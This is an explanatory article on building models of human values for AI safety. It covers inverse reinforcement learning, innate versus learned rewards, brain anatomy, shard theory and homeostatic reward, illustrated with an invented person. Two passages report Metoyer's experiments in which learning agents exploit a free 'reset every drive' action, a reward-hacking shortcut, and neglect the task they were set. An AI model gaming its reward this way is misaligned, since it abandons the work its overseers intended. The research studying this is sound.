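# Building a model of human values from theories of motivation, learning and choice

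## What a value model is and why it needs a theory of motivation

A value model is an explicit account of what a person values, detailed enough to predict the person's choices, feelings or judgements. Economists build simple ones to predict what people will buy, and psychologists build others to explain why people eat, work or seek company. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, took up the subject because an AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some estimate of what they want. Many of their proposals equate a person's values with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or event a number for how good it is at that moment, without specifying what the rule contains. Theories of motivation try to explain what moves people to act, so they are the obvious candidates for filling it in.

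### The basic terms

An example makes the terms easier to keep distinct. Maya, an invented person, is at home one evening. She can eat dinner, phone a friend who has had bad news, practise the piano, or smoke a cigarette even though she has resolved to quit. The numbers in her case are illustrative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". For example, Maya, hungry at seven o'clock, prefers dinner to piano practice.

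A utility function turns a ranking of this kind into numbers, with a higher number for whatever the person prefers. If Maya ranks dinner first, then the call, the piano and the cigarette, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 express her ranking, and so do 900, 12, 5 and 0. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should keep to rankings. Later work, above all by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, gave meaning to the distances between the numbers, but preference remained the starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists construct the utility function to reflect the preference ordering. We therefore can't use the function to explain why Maya puts dinner first.

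The other terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a learner can find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward is the immediate number: the first mouthful of dinner might give Maya 5. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as Maya's habit of cooking whenever she comes home hungry. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, given a policy. In its simplest form, for a situation $s$ and a policy $\pi$,

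$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots \mid s\,]$$

where the $r$'s are the rewards still to come and $E$ stands for their average over what might happen. Reward and value come apart easily. The first minutes of the phone call may be painful for Maya (a reward of −1) and the friend's relief afterwards may be worth 4 to her, so picking up the phone has a value of 3 although the first thing it brings is unpleasant.

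Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this process. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An observer who watches Maya cook and then phone her friend looks for rewards that would make this the best evening available to her. If she then smokes, the observer assigns the cigarette a high reward too, and the resulting account omits her resolution to stop.

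### Sezener's search for the reward program

*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) extended this idea into a general theoretical framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. Most earlier methods assumed an unchanging and fully visible environment, a person who acts optimally or nearly so, and a fixed reward function. Sezener considered these assumptions reasonable for teaching a robot to grasp things but unrealistic for high-level human values, so the framework dropped them.

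The framework has two programs. One, $p_A$, stands for the person's decision-making, and the other, $p_R$, for whatever in the person produces rewards. They take turns with the environment. The decision program reads the latest reward and observation and puts out an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the reward program reads that observation and puts out the next reward. An outsider has a record of the actions $a_{1:n}$ and the observations $o_{1:n}$ but never of the rewards. The task is to find the most probable $p_R$ given that record, and Sezener weights each candidate by

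$$m(p_R \,\|\, a_{1:n}, o_{1:n}) = \sum_{p_A :\, p_A(p_R(o_{1:n}),\, o_{1:n}) = a_{1:n}} 2^{-(l(p_R)+l(p_A))}$$

where $l$ is the length of a program in bits. In words: take one candidate reward program and run it on everything Maya observed, which yields a string of hypothetical rewards. Go through all possible decision programs and keep those that, given these rewards and observations, would have done exactly what Maya did. Each one that survives adds to the candidate's weight, and adds less the longer the two programs are together. Every extra bit halves the contribution. Suppose a reward program that amounts to "food is good when the last meal was long ago" takes 100 bits, while a bare list of Maya's good and bad moments takes 110. If both give the same rewards for the evening, the same decision programs fit both, and the shorter candidate gets 1,024 times the weight.

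Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because it runs over infinitely many programs and some of them never halt. Sezener acknowledges this and suggests approximations or a different measure of simplicity. The formula also contains nothing about people, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what Maya values. It has no terms for hunger, pain or company, so it would apply equally well to an octopus, and a candidate gains weight only by fitting the record and being short. Sezener does borrow one observation from neuroscience, that particular brain areas such as the striatum generate reward signals, but uses it only to justify treating the reward mechanism as a separate program. Sezener also notes in a footnote that the paper uses "goals", "rewards", "utilities" and "values" interchangeably, so it doesn't distinguish between Maya's reward of −1 and her value of 3.

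Sezener proposes that an engineer infer the values of some "good" members of society, remove whatever suits a living body but not a machine, and give a mixture of the rest to an AI system as its own reward mechanism. The robot should value providing humans with food, for instance, but not eating. Sezener calls the method for this an open problem. It is hard to see how anyone could remove the unsuitable values without looking at how the inferred program works inside. If the program outputs a high number when Maya starts her dinner, an engineer would have to separate the part about food from the part about whose hunger the food relieves before changing one and keeping the other.

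### What a model of values should be able to do

Kaj Sotala, who researched the question at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, started instead by listing the properties that any definition of one person's values ought to have. The 2015 essay *Desiderata for a model of human values* scored Sezener's framework against that list, and *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) revised both the list and some of the scores.

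| Criterion | What the model has to do | Sotala's score for Sezener |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Agree with what psychologists know about people | A single reward process looks too simple, though one complex program could stand for the joint output of several |
| Testable | Make predictions definite enough to fail | Too general |
| Functional | Explain how values drive behaviour, in enough detail for a simulation | Arguably not, since the values stay hidden inside the reward function |
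| Integrated with existing theories | Fit with psychology, neuroscience, economics and their neighbours | Possible in principle, absent so far |
| Inner conflict | Represent someone who wants a thing and wants not to want it | A single reward function seems to exclude it |
| Changing values | Let values change, and predict how | No (2015); possible in principle, but the right program is hard to find (2016) |
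| New situations | Extend a person's values to cases the person has never met | No obvious way |

The 2015 essay put usefulness for AI safety engineering above all of these. The 2016 version dropped "functional" as a separate heading and added two requirements, that the model accommodate the full range of differences between people and that it have room for any value a person might hold. The softer score on changing values was a fair correction, because Sezener had explicitly not assumed that rewards stay the same. Testability is a hard standard to meet in this field. Sotala's rival definition, which ties values to the feelings that concepts carry, was not yet specific enough to meet it, by Sotala's own account.

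In both versions, Sotala concluded that existing theories could fill in the details of Sezener's reward function, but that the framework did not integrate any of them.

The "Less Is More" task, which Sotala takes from developmental psychology, illustrates how inner conflict can make choices a poor guide to values. A child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, points at one tray, and receives the other. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five, although they understand the rule. Inferring their values directly from their choices would suggest that they like two treats better than five. Maya's cigarette poses the same difficulty for an adult, with the complication that she probably does want it when she lights it.

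### Why the reasons behind a preference matter

Sotala uses an example from property law to show how a value model might have to handle new situations. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Once there were aeroplanes, this rule would have made every flight across the country a trespass on thousands of properties. Congress declared the airways public and the Supreme Court agreed, which did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Sotala argues that a model could never have arrived at that compromise if it contained only the preference "my land extends upwards without limit" and no record of why anyone held it.

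According to the judgment in *United States v. Causby* on FindLaw, the Causby family raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. From 1942, military aircraft, including heavy bombers, passed 67 feet above the house as they came in to land. About 150 chickens died, many by flying into the walls in fright, and the family gave up the business. In 1946 the Court rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns all the air above the land, which it said "has no place in the modern world". The Causbys still won, because the Court held that flights so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the "enjoyment and use of the land" take something from its owner. Without control of the lowest layer of air, a landowner couldn't put up a building, plant a tree or run a fence.

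So the old rule would ground every airliner, and the simple replacement ("the air is public") would let bombers fly just above the barn. The owner's reason for caring about the air, which is to use the ground beneath it, gives a sensible answer at both heights. The ruling hardly measures anyone's values, since a court also weighs the public interest and two of the seven justices who took part dissented, but it illustrates how the reason behind a preference can apply to a case that the preference itself never covered. Maya's reason for wanting to phone her friend is useful in the same way. Suppose the friend has already gone to bed. Maya will send a kind message for the morning if she wanted to comfort her friend, but ring somebody else if she wanted company.

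The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has turned this observation into a formula. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people value far more than they ever get to show: nearly everyone would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, and few have had occasion to run from one. An observer can still infer the preference, because a scorpion threatens other things that people care about. In the formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is

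$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth for its own sake and $\mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is the difference that $o$ makes, in the person's own estimation, to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$. De Font-Reaulx's example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccination. Say, for illustration, that flu is worth −10 to her, that staying well is worth 0, and that she thinks the injection cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 1.5 to her, with nothing at all for its own sake. If she believed herself immune it would be worth 0. An observer who applied standard inverse reinforcement learning would see her choose the injection and might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, which is false, and would have no way to go on to the conclusion that she wants to avoid flu.

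This recovers much of the information that a utility function discards, but it doesn't specify $r(o)$. If we ask why Miriam wants to avoid flu, and then why she minds feeling ill, we soon reach something she minds for no further reason. We need a theory of motivation to explain what such things are and how people come to mind them.

### Whether a good predictor needs any of this

A reasonable reply is that a black box may be enough if it predicts well. Sotala concedes that treating preferences as black boxes has served economists well, since it lets them model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. Charlie Steiner went further in a comment on Sotala's 2015 essay, arguing that an AI system that learns human values properly will also have to learn human behaviour, including errors and biases, and that this requires a model of more or less the whole world. The system could then work out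 the structure of human values for itself, and the remaining problem would be to specify which parts of its model are the values.

De Font-Reaulx grants that pure statistics can do this in some domains. Spotify, for example, successfully predicts whether a listener will like a band they have never heard. But it relies on data from many other listeners, and no such data exist for an unprecedented outcome. So the disagreement is largely about transfer, meaning how well a predictor works outside the conditions it was fitted to.

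*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared models from economic theory with two popular black-box algorithms on people's choices between simple gambles, and found that the economic models transferred more reliably to new domains. This suggests that theoretical structure helps a model generalize, but the evidence is limited to gambles with two possible outcomes and to algorithms far smaller than the AI systems of 2026. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns that success on one prediction task may not carry over to another, even from two-outcome gambles to gambles with more outcomes, and calls for comparisons across a much broader range of problems.

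Researchers could test whether a value model needs a theory of motivation by fitting a black box and a structured model to the same records of the same people, then changing something the records don't cover. For example, they could feed Maya at five o'clock, give her a nicotine patch, or offer her an option that did not exist last month. The theory adds nothing to prediction if the black box predicts her evening as well as the structured model after every such change, but it is worth including if the black box's errors grow much faster. Predicting choices would still not be enough, because even a perfect forecast that Maya will smoke tonight doesn't determine whether an AI system should remind her where the cigarettes are. Both models would also have to predict what she regrets and what she approves of on reflection. A black box could learn that too, given data on it, so this requirement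 doesn't automatically favour the structured model. The structured model does have better prospects when data are thin, as they usually are for one particular person.

### The order of construction

Anyone who builds the structured kind of model has to make a series of decisions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Choose the innate rewards, the ones that the nervous system produces without having learned to.
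2. Say how a person learns the value of everything else from them.
3. Say how value turns into choice.
4. Join the parts into one model.
5. Fit that model to a particular person and test it.
6. Decide what an AI system may conclude from it.

Each of Maya's four options poses a different problem for someone building the model. Dinner looks easiest because relief of hunger is as good a candidate as any for an innate reward, but its value to her depends on the state of her body and falls as she eats. The phone call does nothing for her body, so the model needs either a reward for other people's welfare or an account of how she learned to care about it. Piano practice is dull tonight, and any benefit will take months. The cigarette is difficult to model because Maya will feel drawn to it even though she may not enjoy it much and has already decided against it.

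## Deciding which rewards are innate and which values are learned

A builder must first decide how much to write into Maya's reward function by hand. The builder could give her an innate reward for everything she seems to care about, including food, friendship, music and keeping a promise to herself. That model would fit her evening easily, but it wouldn't explain how she came to care about pianos or predict what she would value if she had grown up without one. If relief from hunger and pain were her only innate rewards, the builder would have to show how years of learning turned those into a wish to comfort a friend.

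### What evolution would reward

It may seem that evolution should have built in a single reward, for having descendants. That reward would arrive years too late to teach a young animal anything. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to work out what evolution should favour instead. Take a learner, a range of worlds it might be born into, a fitness function $F$ that scores a whole life, and a set $R$ of candidate reward functions. Give the learner one candidate, let it live in a randomly chosen world, and score the life. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score:

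$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; E_{w \sim P}\; E_{h \sim (r,\,w)}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $w$ is a world drawn from the distribution $P$, and $h$ is the history of the learner's life in $w$ when it learns from $r$. The learner has access only to $r$, never to $F$.

In one simulation, an animal's fitness is the number of meals it eats in its lifetime. Water contributes only indirectly, because a thirsty animal cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best one assigned −0.05 to being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because animals that found thirst too unpleasant kept drinking and ate too little.

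*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest account of another simulation, which concerned play. The animal lives on a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms, with boxes in two of the grid's corners. To eat, it has to find a closed box, open it and take the food on the next step, before the food escapes. The boxes' positions differ between worlds but stay fixed for the animal's life. Each life lasts 20,000 steps, and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so the animal can't gain any fitness during childhood. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and box status.

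| Situation | Best reward function found | Best one that distinguishes only eating |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward function, a hungry animal receives a reward of −0.05 at every step except the one on which a box opens, when it receives −0.01. Opening an empty box is therefore slightly better than doing anything else, and the animal spends its childhood running between the boxes and opening them. When food appears at step 10,000, it already knows how to reach and open the boxes, and it immediately eats at close to its full rate. An animal rewarded only for food has to start learning then that boxes are worth opening, and it tends to settle beside one box and wait for it to close.

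The reward for play is as innate in this model as the reward for eating. Singh and colleagues concluded that the two differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness. They also proposed that innate rewards reflect what is true in every environment, such as that boxes can contain food, while the agent learns the value of what is particular to its own, such as a box being in the north-east corner. By that rule, Maya's model can have innate rewards for food and perhaps for company, since every human environment has contained both, but any value it gives to pianos has to be learned.

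The best reward also depends on the learner's weaknesses. In a third simulation, a bird hunts for worms that it cannot see from a distance. When planning, it wrongly expects worms where it found them before. Rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm in a lifetime of 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60. With an added reward for doing things it had not done recently, it ate 409. A bird with a better memory would need less of this added reward. So even if we knew exactly what helped our ancestors reproduce, we could not derive Maya's innate rewards without also knowing how her brain learns.

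All of this shows that selection can produce such rewards in toy worlds whose designers chose the fitness function. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested how well rewards like these work in other settings. A search over innate drives, tied to four generic events such as seeing a new view or picking something up, found a reward that helped agents learn small puzzles with keys and doors. It also helped on a puzzle the search had never used, although agents solved that one in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents with an older reward, hand-wired to that puzzle's key and locked door, solved it in all 20. Metoyer then added a free action, absent during the search, that reset every drive at once. On one of the puzzles the search had used, the agents' average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Cigarettes were also absent from the environments in which human rewards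 evolved, so Maya's cigarettes may be a similar shortcut.

### A large part that learns and a small part that rewards

If evolution did specify a list of rewards, it should be somewhere in the brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, places it in a steering subsystem made up mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, according to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk. This subsystem is largely hardwired, runs reflexes that have to work from birth, and sends rewards to a learning subsystem, which consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and become useful only with experience. On this account, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a child learns to handle other people because different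 rewards train similar learning machinery.

A hardwired reward needs a hardwired trigger, so the steering subsystem does its own sensory processing. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, responds to motion, faces and threats before the visual cortex has finished processing the scene. A newborn's cortex couldn't provide the trigger because it has not yet learned what a face is, and the genome doesn't determine which of its neurons will eventually respond to faces.

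This would make the builder's job much easier. Each entry on the innate list would have to refer to something the hypothalamus or brainstem can detect, such as an empty stomach, a touch or a face-like pattern, so "Maya keeps her resolution" could not be an entry.

The best anatomical evidence for the division comes from cell atlases of the mouse. Researchers make these atlases by measuring which genes are active in very large numbers of single cells, grouping cells with similar activity into types, and mapping where each type sits. In *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) identified about 5,200 groups, over 5,000 of them neuronal. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) found the most types in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla.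 All of these except the hypothalamus are parts of the brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied region, and one estimate, extrapolated from the retina, had put it at up to 1,000 types.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use Byrnes's division to interpret this pattern. They relate the number of cell types $T$ in each region of the mouse brain to its number of neurons $N$ by a power law, $T = cN^{k}$. The exponent $k$ is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If $k$ were 0.3, for example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about twice as many cell types, and if $k$ were 1.3 it would have about twenty times as many. Chen and Macosko think that evolution enlarges the cortex by copying the same few modules, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network without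 changing its code. They think it extends the hypothalamus and brainstem by adding new cell types, because each innate behaviour has its own inputs and outputs. The regression compares regions within one species, so it is only indirect evidence about how any region evolved.

They go further and call the steering subsystem the organism's reward function. A chess program learns all its strategy from a rule that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In their view, the hypothalamus and brainstem give an animal a much longer rule of this kind, with entries for thirst, itch, nausea, loneliness and much else.

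Cell diversity alone doesn't show that a brain region contains many innate rewards. Chen and Macosko's main example of why the brainstem needs so many cell types is swallowing, in which a circuit in the medulla activates dozens of muscles in sequence while monitoring breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. An animal could do all this without any reward. The retina, another of their examples, has dozens of specialised cell types that serve vision. A region full of distinct cell types probably contains many hardwired computations, but some unknown share of these will be reflexes, sensory filters and bodily regulation.

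The count of cell types also depends on how researchers compare the cells. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain more types than the cortex and its neighbours, but that these types resemble one another more closely. Single cortical areas also contain more types than many of the small nuclei deeper in the brain. But cortical types are spread over wide areas while the deeper types are confined to small ones, which fits the picture of a cortex made of copied modules with specialised circuits beneath it.

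Chen and Macosko cite better evidence from experiments on particular cells. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells can produce thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and something like the experience of social isolation. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity, but also déjà vu, which doesn't seem to be a reward. A reflex is still a possible explanation, since the cells might trigger drinking directly without making the mouse thirsty. An experimenter can test for this by letting the mouse press a lever that switches the cells off. If the mouse learns to press it, the cells contribute to reward.

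The atlases therefore make it unlikely that the hypothalamus and brainstem are simple, but we can't tell from them how many innate rewards there are. They are also only a partly independent check on Byrnes. The cell counts are independent of his work, but Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems.

### Shard theory and the genome's limits

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI safety researchers, think that a short list of innate rewards may be enough. In their shard theory, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that reward has built up and that particular situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the person's reward circuits, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell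 a joke. After enough repetitions, the friend's presence alone inclines the person to spend more time together.

Suppose Maya's parents used to smile when she played the piano. She would have acquired an inclination to play, strongest with a piano and an audience in the room and weak when she was alone. The reward function would not need to include music, but it would need to include smiles, unless she had learned to like those too because they came with food and warmth. CHAI's example starts from the smile and doesn't settle whether liking smiles is innate or learned.

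Turner's 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* gives the main reason for keeping the list short. Engineers who want an AI system to value trees expect it to learn the concept of a tree, but they can't write code before training that finds this concept in the network, because they don't know where or in what form it will appear. Turner argues that the same limit applies to the genome. If the cortex learns from scratch, a person's concept of death forms in no predictable place, so the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. The same is true of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or somebody's higher status. The genome could specify a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells leaving the retina are in predictable places.

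Turner doubts that concepts end up in similar enough places in everyone's brain for the genome to hardwire circuits that detect them. People born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about others. Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events of this kind at 3%.

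This estimate seems too confident, since a circuit could find a concept without having its location specified in advance. *Asterisk* describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant has an innate detector for one object setting another in motion. The mover is usually a hand, so the detector labels examples from which the infant learns to recognise hands. Because eyes tend to follow hands, an infant that also has an innate face detector can then learn where people are looking, a concept that neither crude detector contains.

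A critical reviewer of Turner's essay proposes a more general way for the genome to reach learned concepts, through the body. Evolution built circuits controlling fear, hunger and mating long before the cortex existed. The newer parts of the brain learn, among other things, to predict the bodily signals these circuits produce. When somebody thinks of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, the old fear chemistry responds, which the reviewer takes as a sign that learning had already tied the concept to the fear circuit. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that the genome gains access to abstract concepts this way. Byrnes has proposed a similar mechanism, in which parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. *Asterisk* concedes that the biological account of this is still incomplete.

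Songbirds supply some of the evidence that Turner asked for. A young bird memorises the song of an older bird, its tutor, and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond according to whether a note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. Each bird learns from its own tutor, so the genome cannot contain the song, but the bird's brain still rewards a match with it. An innate reward can therefore depend on something learned, at least where evolution has provided a dedicated place to store it. It is much harder to determine whether Maya's brain treats "my friend is suffering" in a similar way, because no one has found a comparable store for friends.

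Some critics point out that human values are partly heritable, but this is only weak evidence for a longer list of innate rewards. Genes that made touch slightly more rewarding, or punishment slightly more memorable, would also make relatives' values more alike, even if no gene specified a value.

The dispute is smaller than it looks for someone building a value model. Byrnes and proponents of shard theory agree that the cortex learns from scratch and that innate rewards train it. They disagree about how complex the innate part is. The replies to Turner mostly describe how a person might learn to attach an old reaction to a new idea. In Maya's model, fear would be an innate response, and her dread of a bad diagnosis would be a learned value based on that response.

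### Testing a candidate for the innate list

Three kinds of evidence can help to decide whether a particular reward belongs on the list. Each can mislead in both directions.

**Early appearance.** A reward that works before an infant has had much chance to learn is probably innate. Singh and colleagues apply this argument to exploration, because children explore very soon after birth, too early to have learned that exploring leads to food. For older animals, they add that a learned reward loses its power unless the thing it predicts keeps turning up, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without this. But animals also learn before birth. In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected to calling a chick's pecking innate, since research had traced it back to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. This is partly why Turner's estimate came down to 3%. Innate rewards can also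 appear late. Sexual desire grows at puberty because the body matures, however little the person has learned about it.

**Presence across cultures and species.** People everywhere may share a value because they have the same innate reward behind it, or because similar lives taught them the same lesson. Every society values shelter, for example, but people could learn to value it from feeling cold and pain, without an innate reward for shelter itself. Comparison with other species helps because rats, for instance, don't learn their habits from human culture, but it would miss any reward that evolved only in the human lineage. A reward that some people seem to lack may still be innate, since genes may make the same drive much stronger in one person than in another.

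A dedicated circuit can be evidence that a reward is innate. Cells that produce thirst when an experimenter activates them, and that an animal will work to switch off, are about the strongest evidence available. A specialised patch of cortex is much weaker evidence, because learning also creates specialised patches, as seen in the reorganised brains of people born blind. An innate reward might also have no dedicated circuit. For example, an innate taste for novelty could depend on signals from all over the cortex, and a search for "novelty cells" would then fail.

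For Maya, relief of hunger meets every criterion for an innate reward. There is also a reasonable case for company. *Asterisk* cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek others. That would support an innate reward for being with people, but it wouldn't show that Maya has one for her friend's relief, which could occur during a phone call while she sits alone. The piano doesn't meet the criteria, so the model will have to derive its value from other rewards.

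The cigarette also fails the first two criteria, since no infant wants one and most societies in history never had them, but the reward function still needs an entry for nicotine's direct effect. Chen and Macosko count addictive substances among the modern stimuli that hijack innate drives, and Maya's brain did not have to learn to respond to nicotine. She did have to learn where to get it, and her attraction to the packet on the table is learned too.

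## Writing bodily needs as reward

Relief of hunger is the item most likely to belong on Maya's list of innate rewards, but a single number can't represent its value, because the reward has to depend on the state of her body as well as on the food.

### Hull's theory and the evidence against it

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces their drives. In this theory, the body has a setpoint for each variable it regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, and drive grows as these variables move away from their setpoints. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food becomes less hungry, so it presses more readily next time. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes this as the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s.

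Several findings counted against the drive-reduction theory. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn to work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Four years later James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for a small electric current to the brain, which met no bodily need. Food injected into a vein does meet a need, but animals don't find it rewarding. Animals also eat, drink and shiver before their bodies have moved away from any setpoint, when there is no drive to reduce.

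### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin, two computational neuroscientists, rebuilt Hull's theory inside reinforcement learning. They describe the body at time $t$ by a list of variables $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, each with a setpoint $h_i^*$. Drive is the distance between the two:

$$D(H_t) = \big(\,|h_{1,t} - h_1^*|^n + \dots + |h_{N,t} - h_N^*|^n\,\big)^{1/m}$$

If an outcome changes the body by $K_t$, its reward is the amount by which drive falls:

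$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $n = 4$ and $m = 3$, and that at seven o'clock Maya is 6 units short of energy and 2 units short of water. Her drive is the cube root of $6^4 + 2^4 = 1312$, or 10.95. A meal that provides 4 units of energy leaves her 2 units short of each, and her drive falls to the cube root of 32, or 3.17. The reward is the drop in drive, 7.8. A second identical meal takes her from 2 units short of energy to 2 units over, which leaves her drive unchanged, so the reward is 0. A third takes her to 6 units over, and the reward is −7.8.

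Keramati and Gutkin require $n > m > 1$, because the drive then reproduces four regularities in animal behaviour. Maya's dinner illustrates them:

| Before dinner | Meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 short of energy, 2 short of water | 4 units | 7.8 |
| The same | 2 units | 4.5 |
| Hungrier: 8 short of energy, 2 short of water | 4 units | 9.5 |
| Thirstier: 6 short of energy, 5 short of water | 4 units | 3.8 |

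A larger meal is worth more, but doubling it doesn't double the reward. Hunger makes food more rewarding, and thirst makes it less so. The diminishing returns also make the simulated person averse to risk. A coin toss between no dinner and a double dinner would be worth only 3.9 to Maya, half as much as one dinner for certain. If $n = m = 2$, the drive would be ordinary straight-line distance, and a person whose only need was food would get the same reward from a small meal whether slightly hungry or starving.

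Older models multiplied the size of the meal by the degree of hunger, so a bigger portion was always better. Drive reduction predicts that value rises with portion size only until the portion exceeds what the body needs, and then falls. An experiment could test this if subjects had to eat the whole portion.

The model fits human choice less closely. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) present the model's caution as compatible with prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice. But in prospect theory people avoid gambles over gains and often accept them over losses, whereas this drive function makes Maya avoid both. The 2014 paper lists this asymmetry among the things the model doesn't yet explain.

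### Why the proof needs discounting

The main theoretical result is that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close to its setpoints as possible. The proof assumes discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $D_0$ is the drive now and $D_1, D_2, \dots$ are the drives to come, the total reward is

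$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Each future drive appears twice, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

Nothing Maya does now can change $D_0$, so the plan with the most reward is the one with the smallest bracketed term, which is the discounted sum of her future departures from the setpoints.

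If $\gamma = 1$, the bracket drops out, and the total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Maya could eat at seven and earn 7.8. She could also go hungry until her drive had risen by 5, then eat a larger meal that left her in the same final state, and earn −5 + 12.8, which is again 7.8. An agent that didn't discount would be indifferent between the two plans, even if waiting meant nearly starving before the meal.

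Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount the future. That seems to claim too much, because the need for discounting comes from defining reward as a *change* in drive. An agent that received a punishment equal to its current drive at every moment would look after its body without discounting. The proof shows that their reward function is a coherent way to write down bodily needs, but it can't show that brains use it.

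The same algebra limits how much relief an agent can collect. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, extends the identity to episodes that end away from the setpoint and shows that total relief never exceeds the starting drive. Cheating can still displace a task despite this limit. Metoyer gave artificial agents three needs, together worth at most 0.75, and a puzzle whose reward, added to the relief available along the way, exceeded that amount. Agents that also had the same kind of free reset as in Metoyer's earlier experiment solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it. They failed to learn the plan that earned the most reward, which was to use the reset once or twice and still solve the puzzle. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, agents solved the puzzle in every run. Results from grid puzzles and one standard learning algorithm are weak evidence about people,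 but they are another reason to consider the learner when choosing a reward function.

### Acting before the need arises

One failure of Hull's theory was that it didn't explain anticipation, and Keramati and Gutkin tested their model on a 1980 experiment that showed it in rats. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. The experimenters injected rats with alcohol once a day, always after a distinctive cue, and took their temperature four times over the next two hours. It fell markedly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

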